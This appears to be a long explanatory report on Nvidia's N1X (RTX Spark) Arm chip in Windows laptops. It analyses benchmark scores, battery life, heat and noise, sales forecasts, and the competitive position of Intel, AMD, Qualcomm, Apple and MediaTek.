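CPU tests usually give a single-core score, for how fast one core works alone, and a multi-core score, for how fast all the cores work together. Geekbench runs short versions of everyday tasks, such as compressing files and editing photos. Cinebench renders a detailed 3D scene on the CPU. Both have Arm versions, so emulation does not lower the N1X's scores.

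Chiappetta listed low single-core scores among the chip's drawbacks. Hellard (2026), in *The Microsoft Surface Laptop Ultra has all the on-device AI*, made the same complaint about Microsoft's laptop but praised its multi-core speed. These are the single-core scores of some competing laptop chips in Geekbench 6.6, from Notebookcheck:

| Chip | Single-core score |
|---|---|
| Apple M5 Max | 4,335 |
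| Apple M5 Pro | 4,295 |
| Apple M5 | 4,195 |
| Qualcomm Snapdragon X2 Elite (X2E-94-100) | 3,826 |
| Intel Core Ultra 9 290HX Plus | 3,147 |

An N1X prototype running Linux scored 3,096 in an earlier version of Geekbench 6 in June 2025. That is almost the same as the score of the Intel chip, one of the fastest x86 processors for laptops, but 29% below the M5 Max's. Tom's Hardware's *Two variants of Nvidia's RTX Spark show up on Geekbench* reported before the launch that the 20-core version beat most x86 laptop chips even in single-core speed, which the prototype's score helps explain. The N1X looks slow mainly beside Apple's and Qualcomm's newest chips, but a laptop that starts at $2,599 is likely to be compared with Apple's.

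The results are similar in Cinebench 2024. A pre-production Surface scored 123 points in the single-core test, according to WhatPSU's *In-Depth Look at the Microsoft Surface Laptop Ultra*. AMD's Ryzen AI Max+ 395 scores about 115, and Apple's M4 chips, a generation older than the M5, score about 175.

Part of the gap comes from clock speed. The N1X's large cores run at up to 4.1 gigahertz and the M5's at about 4.6, which is 12% faster. But the M5 Max's Geekbench score is 40% higher than the prototype's:

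1.40 ÷ 1.12 = 1.25

Apple's core therefore seems to do about a quarter more work in each clock cycle. Nvidia could not close that gap with better cooling or a new driver, because it comes from the design of the core Nvidia uses, which Arm introduced in 2024.

Someone moving from another Windows laptop is unlikely to notice a problem. A web page that needs half a second of calculation on an M5 Max would need about 0.7 seconds on the N1X. The difference is more annoying in long jobs that can't be divided among several cores. A job like this that takes ten minutes on the M5 Max would take 14 on the N1X, or about 15 if the program runs under Prism with the 5 to 10% loss that Nvidia claims.

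### All the cores together

The N1X does better when a program can use all 20 cores, as many programs for rendering, compressing files and compiling code can. This table shows how its multi-core speed compared with other chips in tests before the launch:

| Compared with | The N1X was | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Apple M5 Pro and M5 Max | Almost a third slower | Geekbench 6.6 |
| Apple M4 Pro | Slower | Geekbench, Cinebench 2024 |
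| Qualcomm Snapdragon X2 Elite | Slower | Geekbench |
| Apple M3 Max | About equal | Geekbench, Cinebench 2026 |
| Intel Core Ultra 9 290HX Plus | About equal | Geekbench 6.6 |
| Intel Core Ultra X9 388H | Faster | Geekbench 7 |
| AMD Ryzen AI Max+ 395 | Faster | Geekbench 7 |

Notebookcheck made the comparisons with the M5 and 290HX Plus. TweakTown compared the N1X with the Snapdragon and the older Apple chips in Geekbench, and PlayGround.ru's *NVIDIA RTX Spark N1X превзошёл Ryzen AI Max+ 395* reported the Geekbench 7 results. The pre-production Surface scored 1,386 points in Cinebench 2024 and 5,771 in Cinebench 2026. The two versions use different scales.

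Finished laptops have not changed this ranking. Barr tested a Surface with the 20-core chip and 128 GB of memory and found it slower than an M5 Max MacBook Pro in CPU and GPU tests. If the N1X runs at two-thirds of the Mac's speed, a job that takes the Mac an hour would take the N1X an hour and a half.

The N1X has 20 cores, but in Cinebench 2024 the prototype's multi-core score was only about 11 times its single-core score. Half of the cores are small A725s. If each does 40% as much work as a large core, which is a rough assumption, all 20 could do the work of at most 14 large ones. The rest of the loss probably comes from lower clock speeds, since the chip cannot run every core at its maximum within its power limit, and from cores sharing caches and memory.

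According to TweakTown's *NVIDIA RTX Spark N1X Cinebench score spotted, matches the Apple M3 MAX*, the tester used a hidden high-performance setting and the chip drew about 50 watts. WhatPSU put the power limit at 80 watts. The CPU evidently could not use all 80 watts by itself, so a laptop with a 45-watt limit should lose little speed in a CPU test. It would lose much more when the GPU is also busy.

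The 18-core version in the $2,599 Surface has a tenth fewer CPU cores, so its multi-core score should be roughly a tenth lower at the same clock speeds. Its single-core speed should be almost the same. The difference in graphics is larger, because the GPU has a sixth fewer CUDA cores. The cheapest model should therefore be somewhat slower than Barr's results suggest, especially in 3D work.

### 3D rendering and video editing

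Immature software held back the GPU in the pre-production Surface. Ferreira reported 26 to 31 frames a second in Port Royal, a ray-tracing test, and 20 to 21 in the more demanding Nomad test. Those results were close to those of an RTX 3060, a desktop graphics card from 2021. The laptop RTX 5070, which Nvidia uses for comparison, is faster than the RTX 3060.

The prototype came with a graphics driver from November 2025 that, according to Notebookcheck, made the GPU's clock speed fluctuate and crashed some programs. A newer preview driver lowered the speed in some tests, raised it in another and made the screen lock up. The CPU scores are still useful because they depend little on the graphics driver, but the prototype's GPU scores are a poor guide to the laptops on sale. The finished machines did much better, judging by the praise from Tom's Guide and Chiappetta.

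Barr found that the M5 Max has the faster GPU, which seems to conflict with Tom's Guide's result. The choice of tests is a likely reason. Nvidia's chip has an advantage in programs written for CUDA, including many AI and 3D programs. The M5 Max has twice the memory bandwidth, so it can be faster when the GPU spends much of its time waiting for data.

Rendering in Blender should suit the N1X better than most games do. Blender renders by ray tracing, which the GPU has special circuits for. The CPU mainly prepares the scene, so slow single-core performance matters less. Nvidia's comparison with the laptop RTX 5070 is believable for rendering because the full N1X has a third more CUDA cores, although it has to run them on less power. The N1X has a clearer advantage in large scenes that don't fit into the card's 8 GB of memory.

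Video export is harder to summarise in one score because the computer has to decode the original video, apply colour changes and effects, and encode the result. If the effects run at 50 frames a second and the encoder at 150, a ten-minute film with 18,000 frames takes six minutes to export, because the encoder has to wait for frames from the effects stage. A faster encoder would make no difference. Without effects, the encoder could finish in two minutes.

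The N1X should therefore do well with films that need heavy GPU effects or AI tools, such as noise removal. For simple exports, Apple's Max chips have the advantage of two video encoders, while Nvidia lists only one for the GB10. Apple also includes circuits for ProRes, its own format for professional video. Which computer does better can depend on how many effects a test uses, so an editor choosing between them should compare them with a typical project.

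### How long is "all day"?

Nvidia advertises "All-Day Battery Life" for RTX Spark laptops. Microsoft made the same promise for the Surface in June, but The Shortcut's *Microsoft unveils powerful Surface Laptop Ultra with Nvidia RTX Spark chip* noted that it was unclear what kind of use Microsoft meant.

Microsoft's own battery test was easy. According to the notes on its product page, *Surface Laptop Ultra*, the company played a 1080p, 24-frames-a-second video stored on the laptop until the battery ran out. The screen was set to 150 nits, which is fairly dim for a laptop. Dedicated circuits decode such a video, so the CPU and most of the GPU are almost idle. The Wi-Fi was connected but was not used to stream the video. Microsoft used a pre-production laptop with the 20-core chip and 64 GB of memory.

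Reviewers reached quite different verdicts:

| Reviewer | Verdict on battery life |
|---|---|
| Barr | Enough for a work day |
| Chiappetta | "Decent" |
| Hellard | "Mediocre" |
| Hanson | "Drastically shorter" than the MacBook Pro's |

The last comes from Hanson's (2026) TechRadar article, *Microsoft Surface Laptop Ultra with the Nvidia RTX Spark chip*, which compared the Surface with Apple's latest laptops. Barr and Hanson may both be right, since a laptop can last through a work day and still run out many hours before a MacBook.

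A laptop's battery life in hours is its battery capacity in watt-hours divided by its average power use in watts. Asus's ProArt P16 has a 99-watt-hour battery, according to Notebookcheck's *Asus ProArt P16 launching with 1,600 nit Tandem OLED display*. That is about as large as laptop batteries get, because airlines generally require special permission for anything above 100 watt-hours. To last eight hours, the laptop can use at most 12.4 watts on average.

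The pre-production Surface drew 7 to 8 watts when idle in its most economical mode and 23 watts in performance mode, according to WhatPSU. The table applies these and other power levels to the Asus battery:

| Use | Power | Time on 99 watt-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Idle, economical mode | 7–8 W | 12–14 hours |
| Idle, performance mode | 23 W | 4.3 hours |
| CPU at work in Cinebench, chip only | About 50 W | 2 hours |
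| CPU and GPU at the laptop limit, chip only | 80 W | 1.2 hours |

The last two times would be shorter in practice, because the screen, storage and fans also use power. If playing a film adds two watts to the idle power draw in the economical mode, the battery would last a little over ten hours.

These figures show how reviewers could disagree about the same laptop. Suppose someone spends a working day on e-mail and documents at 10 watts, but also runs an AI model or a render at 60 watts for 20 minutes:

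7 hours 40 minutes × 10 W + 20 minutes × 60 W ≈ 97 watt-hours

The battery lasts just long enough for a day of office work. With an hour of heavy work, the day's total energy use would be 130 watt-hours, and the laptop would run out well before the end of the day. "All day" is therefore a fair claim for office work, but not for the AI and 3D work that Nvidia uses to sell the computer.

The power mode affects battery life even more than a short render does. In performance mode, the prototype would have drained the 99-watt-hour battery in little more than four hours while idle. Ferreira listed the high idle power as one of the prototype's unresolved problems, so Microsoft may have reduced it before the launch. Owners who get poor battery life should still check the power mode first.

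Apple's advantage is greatest under light workloads. The company rated its 16-inch MacBook Pro with the M4 Max at up to 21 hours of video streaming on a 100-watt-hour battery, which is an average of 4.8 watts. The prototype Surface used more than that while idle. One likely reason is the position of the N1X's video decoder, which keeps part of the GPU die on during video playback.

Battery life also depends on the screen. The ProArt P16 has a 4K OLED screen, in which each pixel produces its own light, so a white document uses much more power than a dark film. The Surface's mini-LED screen has a backlight, and its power use depends less on the picture. An OLED laptop may therefore do very well in a video test but less well with web pages and spreadsheets. A fair comparison would use the same brightness and task, and take battery capacity into account.

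### Does it slow down without the charger?

A powerful gaming laptop can draw 200 watts or more from the wall. Its battery cannot safely supply that much for long, so the laptop reduces the power of its CPU and GPU when it is unplugged. Games and renders can then run at half speed or less.

The N1X needs at most about 80 watts in a laptop, which a large battery can supply. A week before the launch, Tom's Guide's *I didn’t believe an Nvidia RTX Spark laptop would have the same* tried to disprove Nvidia's claim that performance is the same on battery power, and found it was true. Barr also listed strong unplugged performance among the Surface's advantages. Even the prototype's GPU was equally fast with and without the charger.

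This helps someone who edits video on a train or shows a 3D model to a client. But at full speed, if the chip draws 80 watts and the rest of the laptop draws 15, a 99-watt-hour battery would last just over an hour. If Blender takes a minute to render each frame, that is enough for about 60 frames, or two and a half seconds of film. Barr's statement that these laptops do not trade away battery life for power holds for short bursts of work, but not for rendering a whole scene unplugged.

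### Heat and fan noise

Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, which the fans have to blow out of the case. Microsoft says the Surface Laptop Ultra's cooling system has up to 2.5 times the thermal capacity of an earlier model's. The extra cooling may be one reason for the laptop's size. Barr found that, at 18 millimetres, it is thicker than both MacBook Pros. It weighs 4.5 pounds (about 2 kilograms), almost a pound more than the 14-inch MacBook Pro, and Hellard and Hanson both complained about the weight.

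The power limit has a large effect on noise. Removing 80 watts of heat instead of 45 takes about 78% more air if the temperatures stay the same, so the same fans have to turn about 78% faster. A common engineering rule estimates the increase in noise from the ratio of the speeds:

50 × log₁₀(80 ÷ 45) ≈ 12.5 decibels

People usually hear an increase of ten decibels as about twice as loud. Larger fans or a hotter case would reduce the difference, so two laptops with the same chip and power limit can sound quite different. For long renders in a quiet room, a lower power mode may be worth the extra time.

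## Who is buying these PCs, and what has changed for rival chipmakers?

It is too early to know how many people have bought an RTX Spark computer. By early December 2026, neither Nvidia nor the PC makers had published a sales figure. The laptops had been on sale for seven weeks and the desktops for less than three.

The numbers in the press are forecasts for RTX Spark and estimates for its competitors. Most are for shipments, the computers that manufacturers send to shops and business customers. Shipments can exceed sales for months if unsold computers pile up in warehouses.

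### What Nvidia's results reveal

Nvidia's latest quarter ended on 25 October, nine days after the first laptops went on sale. PC makers need the chips well before launch, so the quarter probably includes the first substantial N1X revenue. Nvidia counts this revenue in its Edge Computing segment, along with graphics cards.

Secwatch.observer reported that the segment grew 42%, or about $2.4 billion. If Nvidia charged $500 per N1X, it would have had to sell nearly five million to explain that growth. That is far too many for a first quarter, so most of the growth must have come from other products.

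The next results will cover the first full quarter of laptop sales, but total revenue will still be a poor measure of PC sales. Nvidia expects revenue of $130 billion, plus or minus 3%, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*, a copy of the company's press release. That 3% margin is $3.9 billion, the price of almost eight million chips at $500 each.

### The forecast of ten million laptops

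The most widely quoted forecast comes from Ming-Chi Kuo, an analyst known for his contacts in Apple's supply chain. Notebookcheck's *Nvidia N1X/N1 laptops vs MacBook Neo* reported on 31 May 2026, the day before the unveiling, that Kuo expected shipments of about ten million laptops over two years. He saw them as a niche product for "AI power users", but thought shipments could rise if prices were competitive and Windows made good use of AI models running on the PC.

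Five million laptops a year would be about 3% of the 150 million that Huang has given as the size of the market. Sohail, in *MacBook Neo Racked Up More Than 10% Of RTX Spark's Two-Year Shipment*, compared the forecast with estimates of Apple's shipments from the research firm IDC:

| Computer | Number | Period | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| N1X and N1 laptops | 10 million | Two years | Forecast by Kuo |
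| MacBook Neo | 10 million | 2026 | Forecast by Kuo |
| MacBook Neo | 1.1 million | Just over three months | Estimate by IDC |
| M5 MacBook Air | 0.9 million | Same comparison | Estimate by IDC |
| M5 MacBook Pro | 0.55 million | Same comparison | Estimate by IDC |

Kuo's forecast of ten million laptops with Nvidia's chip in two years works out to an average of 1.25 million every three months. That is about as fast as the very popular MacBook Neo, Apple's cheapest laptop at $599, has shipped, and more than twice as fast as the M5 MacBook Pro. Sohail was impressed that the Neo had reached more than 10% of RTX Spark's forecast two-year total in just over three months, but three months is 12.5% of two years, so the Neo was not ahead of the pace Kuo expects from Nvidia's laptops.

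Kuo's number looks optimistic at current prices. It includes laptops with the smaller N1, which Nvidia has not launched. Sohail also cites estimates from the bank Morgan Stanley that N1 laptops would start at $1,799 and N1X laptops, by which he means those with the 20-core chip, at $2,899. The 20-core Surface starts at $3,700. Without a cheaper N1 model, the total could easily be well below ten million.

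IDC's estimate also fits poorly with Kuo's forecast for the Neo, since Apple would have to ship the other 8.9 million in the rest of the year. Analysts' figures for a single laptop can evidently differ widely, even when it has been on sale for months.

### A bad year to launch a PC

Nvidia entered a shrinking market. *Memory Shortage Chokes The PC Market Into A 4% Q2 Decline* (Mujtaba, 2026) reported that among the large manufacturers, only Asus and Apple grew in the second quarter. In the United States, shipments fell 7%, and the research firm Omdia expected no recovery until 2029, according to *U.S PC shipments drop 7%* (Martindale, 2026).

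Forecasts for the whole year were worse. DIGITIMES's *PC寒冬三大看點* (2026) reported in August that several research firms expected global PC shipments to fall by about 10% in 2026, or 15% in the worst case. Memory and storage had become much more expensive, and processors were in short supply.

These costs hurt cheap laptops most. In *TrendForce expects declining global laptop shipments to slow manufacturing exodus from China*, Khullar (2026) reported a forecast that the processor, memory and storage would reach 68% of the cost of a mainstream laptop's parts. If the parts cost $500, that leaves $160 for the screen, case, battery, keyboard and everything else, so the manufacturer has little room to save money on them.

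The shortage may therefore hurt RTX Spark less than an ordinary laptop. If 16 GB of memory cost $100 more, the price of a $500 laptop would rise by 20%. The same increase per gigabyte would add $150 to the $2,599 Surface, or about 6%. Martindale also reports that the squeeze on budget PCs helped Dell become the top vendor. But computers for schools and businesses were holding up better than the rest of the market, according to DIGITIMES, and Nvidia has no cheap model for those customers.

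### Market shares before the launch

The Journal puts Intel's share of Windows PC processors at about 70%, a figure that includes both laptops and desktops. AMD is stronger in desktops than in laptops. Mercury Research, which tracks processor sales, put AMD's share of x86 chips in the third quarter of 2025 at about 34% for desktops and 22% for laptops. These percentages leave out Arm chips, so they are not directly comparable with the Journal's.

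Windows PCs with Arm chips still had a small share of the market. The research firm Canalys estimated that manufacturers shipped 720,000 PCs with Qualcomm's Snapdragon X chips in the third quarter of 2024, or 0.8% of all PCs. A few months later, Qualcomm claimed more than 10% of Windows laptops priced above $800 in American shops. Both figures can be right, because Qualcomm's excludes cheaper laptops, most business purchases and sales in every other country.

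At the 2024 rate, Qualcomm's partners would have shipped about 2.9 million PCs a year. Kuo's figure of five million would make Nvidia the larger supplier of Arm chips for Windows, unless Qualcomm's shipments have grown a lot since then.

### Intel

Bloomberg described RTX Spark as an attempt to loosen Intel's "stranglehold" on PCs. Even if every laptop in Kuo's forecast replaced one with an Intel processor, however, Intel would lose only about 5% of its laptop chips:

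5 million ÷ (70% × 150 million) ≈ 4.8%

*RTX Spark laptops have arrived, aimed at the x86 halo* (Quijano, 2026) describes the new machines as direct competitors to premium, enthusiast and gaming laptops. The loss of revenue could be larger because those laptops contain some of Intel's most expensive laptop processors.

Many of these laptops also contain an Nvidia graphics card. When a buyer chooses RTX Spark instead, Intel loses a processor sale and Nvidia loses a graphics card sale. Nvidia gains most from people who would otherwise have bought a MacBook or a laptop with built-in graphics.

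Intel's closest rival to the N1X for thin laptops is the Core Ultra X9 388H, which also combines a CPU with a fairly large GPU. Its memory bus is half as wide as the N1X's and has about half the bandwidth, so it is a weaker choice for large language models. For desktops, Intel has the Arc Pro B70, a separate workstation graphics card that generated text faster than the N1X when serving a single user in StorageReview's November test.

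Intel's public response in June was muted. Chang (2026), in *Nvidia unveils AI PC vision as Intel offers reflection*, wrote that Intel's Computex appearance underwhelmed some observers because it offered no comparable product news. Intel's planned chip with Nvidia graphics is a more direct response, but it may not arrive until 2028.

### AMD

AMD is the hardest rival for Nvidia to beat on price. In late November, the cheapest RTX Spark machine with 128 GB of memory cost about 70% more than the $3,500 AMD equivalent, and 50% more than AMD's own Ryzen AI Halo, a compact computer for AI developers.

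AMD's Ryzen AI Max+ 395 and the N1X differ much less in how fast they generate text with a language model than in price. AMD's chip has only about 15% less memory bandwidth, and because it is an x86 chip, it avoids the N1X's problems with old programs and drivers.

Nvidia is better for processing long prompts, generating images and running software that requires CUDA. A developer who already works with CUDA may save enough time to justify paying an extra $2,500. AMD is the better buy for someone who only wants to chat with a large model at home.

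### Qualcomm

Qualcomm has the most similar technology, since it also makes Arm chips for Windows. Its Snapdragon X2 Elite has the faster CPU, while the N1X has a far more powerful GPU.

Nvidia and Qualcomm mostly serve different customers for now. The first Copilot+ PCs with Qualcomm chips started at $999 in 2024, and Qualcomm markets its chips mainly on battery life and everyday speed. A student who wants a light laptop for essays has little reason to pay $2,599 for a Surface with a large GPU.

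The N1 would change that. A laptop priced at Morgan Stanley's figure of $1,799 would compete with Qualcomm's better models, and buyers might accept a slower CPU to get Nvidia graphics.

### Apple

Apple competes with Nvidia at both ends of the market. The MacBook Pro is the obvious alternative for people who edit video or run AI models, while the Neo attracts buyers who can't afford RTX Spark. Kuo raised his 2026 forecast for the Neo from five million to ten million. He attributed its popularity to its low price, its design and how well it works with iPhones, none of which depends on AI.

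Microsoft compared RTX Spark with the MacBook Pro at its October event. Quijano reports that Microsoft claimed up to 2.1 times faster time to first token, 4.3 times faster image generation and 6.2 times faster video generation than with Apple's M5 Pro, and warns that the company disclosed few of its test methods.

The choice of tests favoured Nvidia. Time to first token (how long a model takes to read the prompt and begin its answer) and image generation both depend on computing power. The two chips should generate the rest of the answer at similar speeds. Microsoft also compared Nvidia's chip with the M5 Pro rather than the faster M5 Max.

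Apple's prices were competitive before the memory shortage. In late 2024 it charged $4,699 for a 14-inch MacBook Pro with an M4 Max chip, 128 GB of memory and 1 TB of storage, about $1,200 less than the Surface now costs with the same memory and storage. Thurrott noted that Apple announced new chips and Macs shortly before the RTX Spark launch, and thought Microsoft had no response ready. Comparisons with the M5 will soon be out of date.

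### A partner that also competes

MediaTek also makes laptop chips without Nvidia. It says it designed the Dimensity CX C10 Max for an upcoming laptop called a Googlebook. So it can gain from the spread of Arm laptops even if RTX Spark sells poorly.

*Nvidia, MediaTek deepen 20-year chip ties* (Chen, 2026) traces this mixed relationship back more than 20 years to the market for PC chipsets, the chips that connect a processor to the rest of the computer. An earlier article, *Nvidia's RTX Spark reveals Jensen Huang's bigger AI agent fight* (Chen, 2026), argues that RTX Spark is part of a larger contest with Apple and Google over the devices on which people will use AI, which would mean that MediaTek is supplying two of the competitors.

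### What share prices can tell

Investors' reaction on 1 June is weak evidence of how RTX Spark will affect the chipmakers. The Journal had reported the chip in February, so share prices may already have reflected much of the news. Huang also talked about data-centre products in the same speech, which matter far more to Nvidia's profits. If Intel's or Qualcomm's shares fell that day, investors may have feared a new competitor, but the fall would not show that customers wanted the product.

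Nvidia's own shares moved far more in the autumn, for reasons unrelated to PCs. Takahashi (2026) reported in *Nvidia's October quarter earnings hit $115.8B, up 103%* that the company's market value had fallen from $5.5 trillion to $3.72 trillion in a month. He attributed the fall to a general sell-off of AI shares after the American elections and to Huang's resignation. The $1.78 trillion loss equals about 54 years of revenue from the whole Edge Computing segment at its current rate.

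Nvidia's business was growing at the time. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reported that management had raised its growth forecast for the next fiscal year from 70% to about 75%. Anyone judging RTX Spark by Nvidia's share price that month would have thought the launch was a disaster, without any evidence about the computers.

### Will Nvidia help other Arm PCs?

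Digital Trends argued in October 2026 that Nvidia's arrival would help Qualcomm by widening the market for Arm PCs. Microsoft made the argument more generally in a post quoted by Thurrott, saying that as more people buy Arm computers, developers have more reason to adapt their programs, and the larger choice of programs attracts more buyers. Counterpoint Research's *Dawn of the Local AI Inference Machine* (2026) credits RTX Spark in its subtitle with accelerating "the Arm revolution", although the report came out in June, four months before RTX Spark PCs went on sale.

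Nvidia has persuaded game companies to work on Arm versions of their anti-cheat software, which Qualcomm had struggled to get. An Arm anti-cheat driver does not inherently need an Nvidia GPU, so the same work could make *F1 25* or *Battlefield 6* playable on a Snapdragon laptop with fast enough graphics. Native Arm versions of Adobe's programs can also help Qualcomm's customers. According to Quijano, Huang said Nvidia had tested more than 1,200 applications. Any bugs that developers fix in their Arm code may disappear on other Arm PCs too.

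However, Qualcomm gains little if developers adapt their software mainly for CUDA and DLSS, which work only on Nvidia hardware. Microsoft also has an interest in an optimistic forecast, since it sells both Windows and one of the RTX Spark laptops.

### Or leave most of the market untouched?

In June, TechNews' *RTX Spark 超級晶片攻 AI PC，能否改寫市場引關注* (2026) reported one analysis that Nvidia was betting on unproven demand. Another analyst thought Nvidia could change the market if AI agents became more common.

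Kuo's argument supports the doubters. Most people use AI through a website or an app, and the computing happens in a data centre, so a $599 MacBook can give them the same answers as a $5,900 Surface. Kuo thought "AI PC" marketing had done little for sales. For many people to replace their computers, he thought, Windows would have to connect AI with their data across programs while protecting their privacy.

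The prices and the low forecast both suggest that Nvidia will not affect most of the market for the next year or two. That also limits how much Nvidia can help Qualcomm. Developers of expensive creative software and big-budget games will notice a few million wealthy customers, but makers of older devices, such as label printers, probably will not write Arm drivers for them.

### Could buyers end up with less choice?

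A different worry is that Nvidia could become too strong. In August, TechRadar's *How Nvidia RTX Spark will change laptops forever... for better and worse* included the line "Unified at all costs?" Buyers of a chip like the N1X cannot pair its Nvidia GPU with another company's faster CPU, or add memory later. Nvidia already supplied more than 90% of new graphics cards for desktop PCs in 2025, according to Jon Peddie Research. If it kept its best laptop graphics for its own processors, Intel and AMD would struggle to replace them.

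So far the opposite has happened. TechNews' *輝達、聯發科、高通搶攻筆電晶片！PC 市場飽和論紛飛，巨頭仍參戰* (2026) described the PC processor market as more crowded than ever, with Nvidia, MediaTek and Qualcomm all pushing into it while shipments fell. Nvidia still sells graphics cards for Intel and AMD laptops, and it has agreed to put GPUs inside Intel's processors, which would give buyers another x86 option. The worry would be much more serious if Nvidia delayed or cancelled those chips, or began releasing new laptop graphics on its own Arm processors first.
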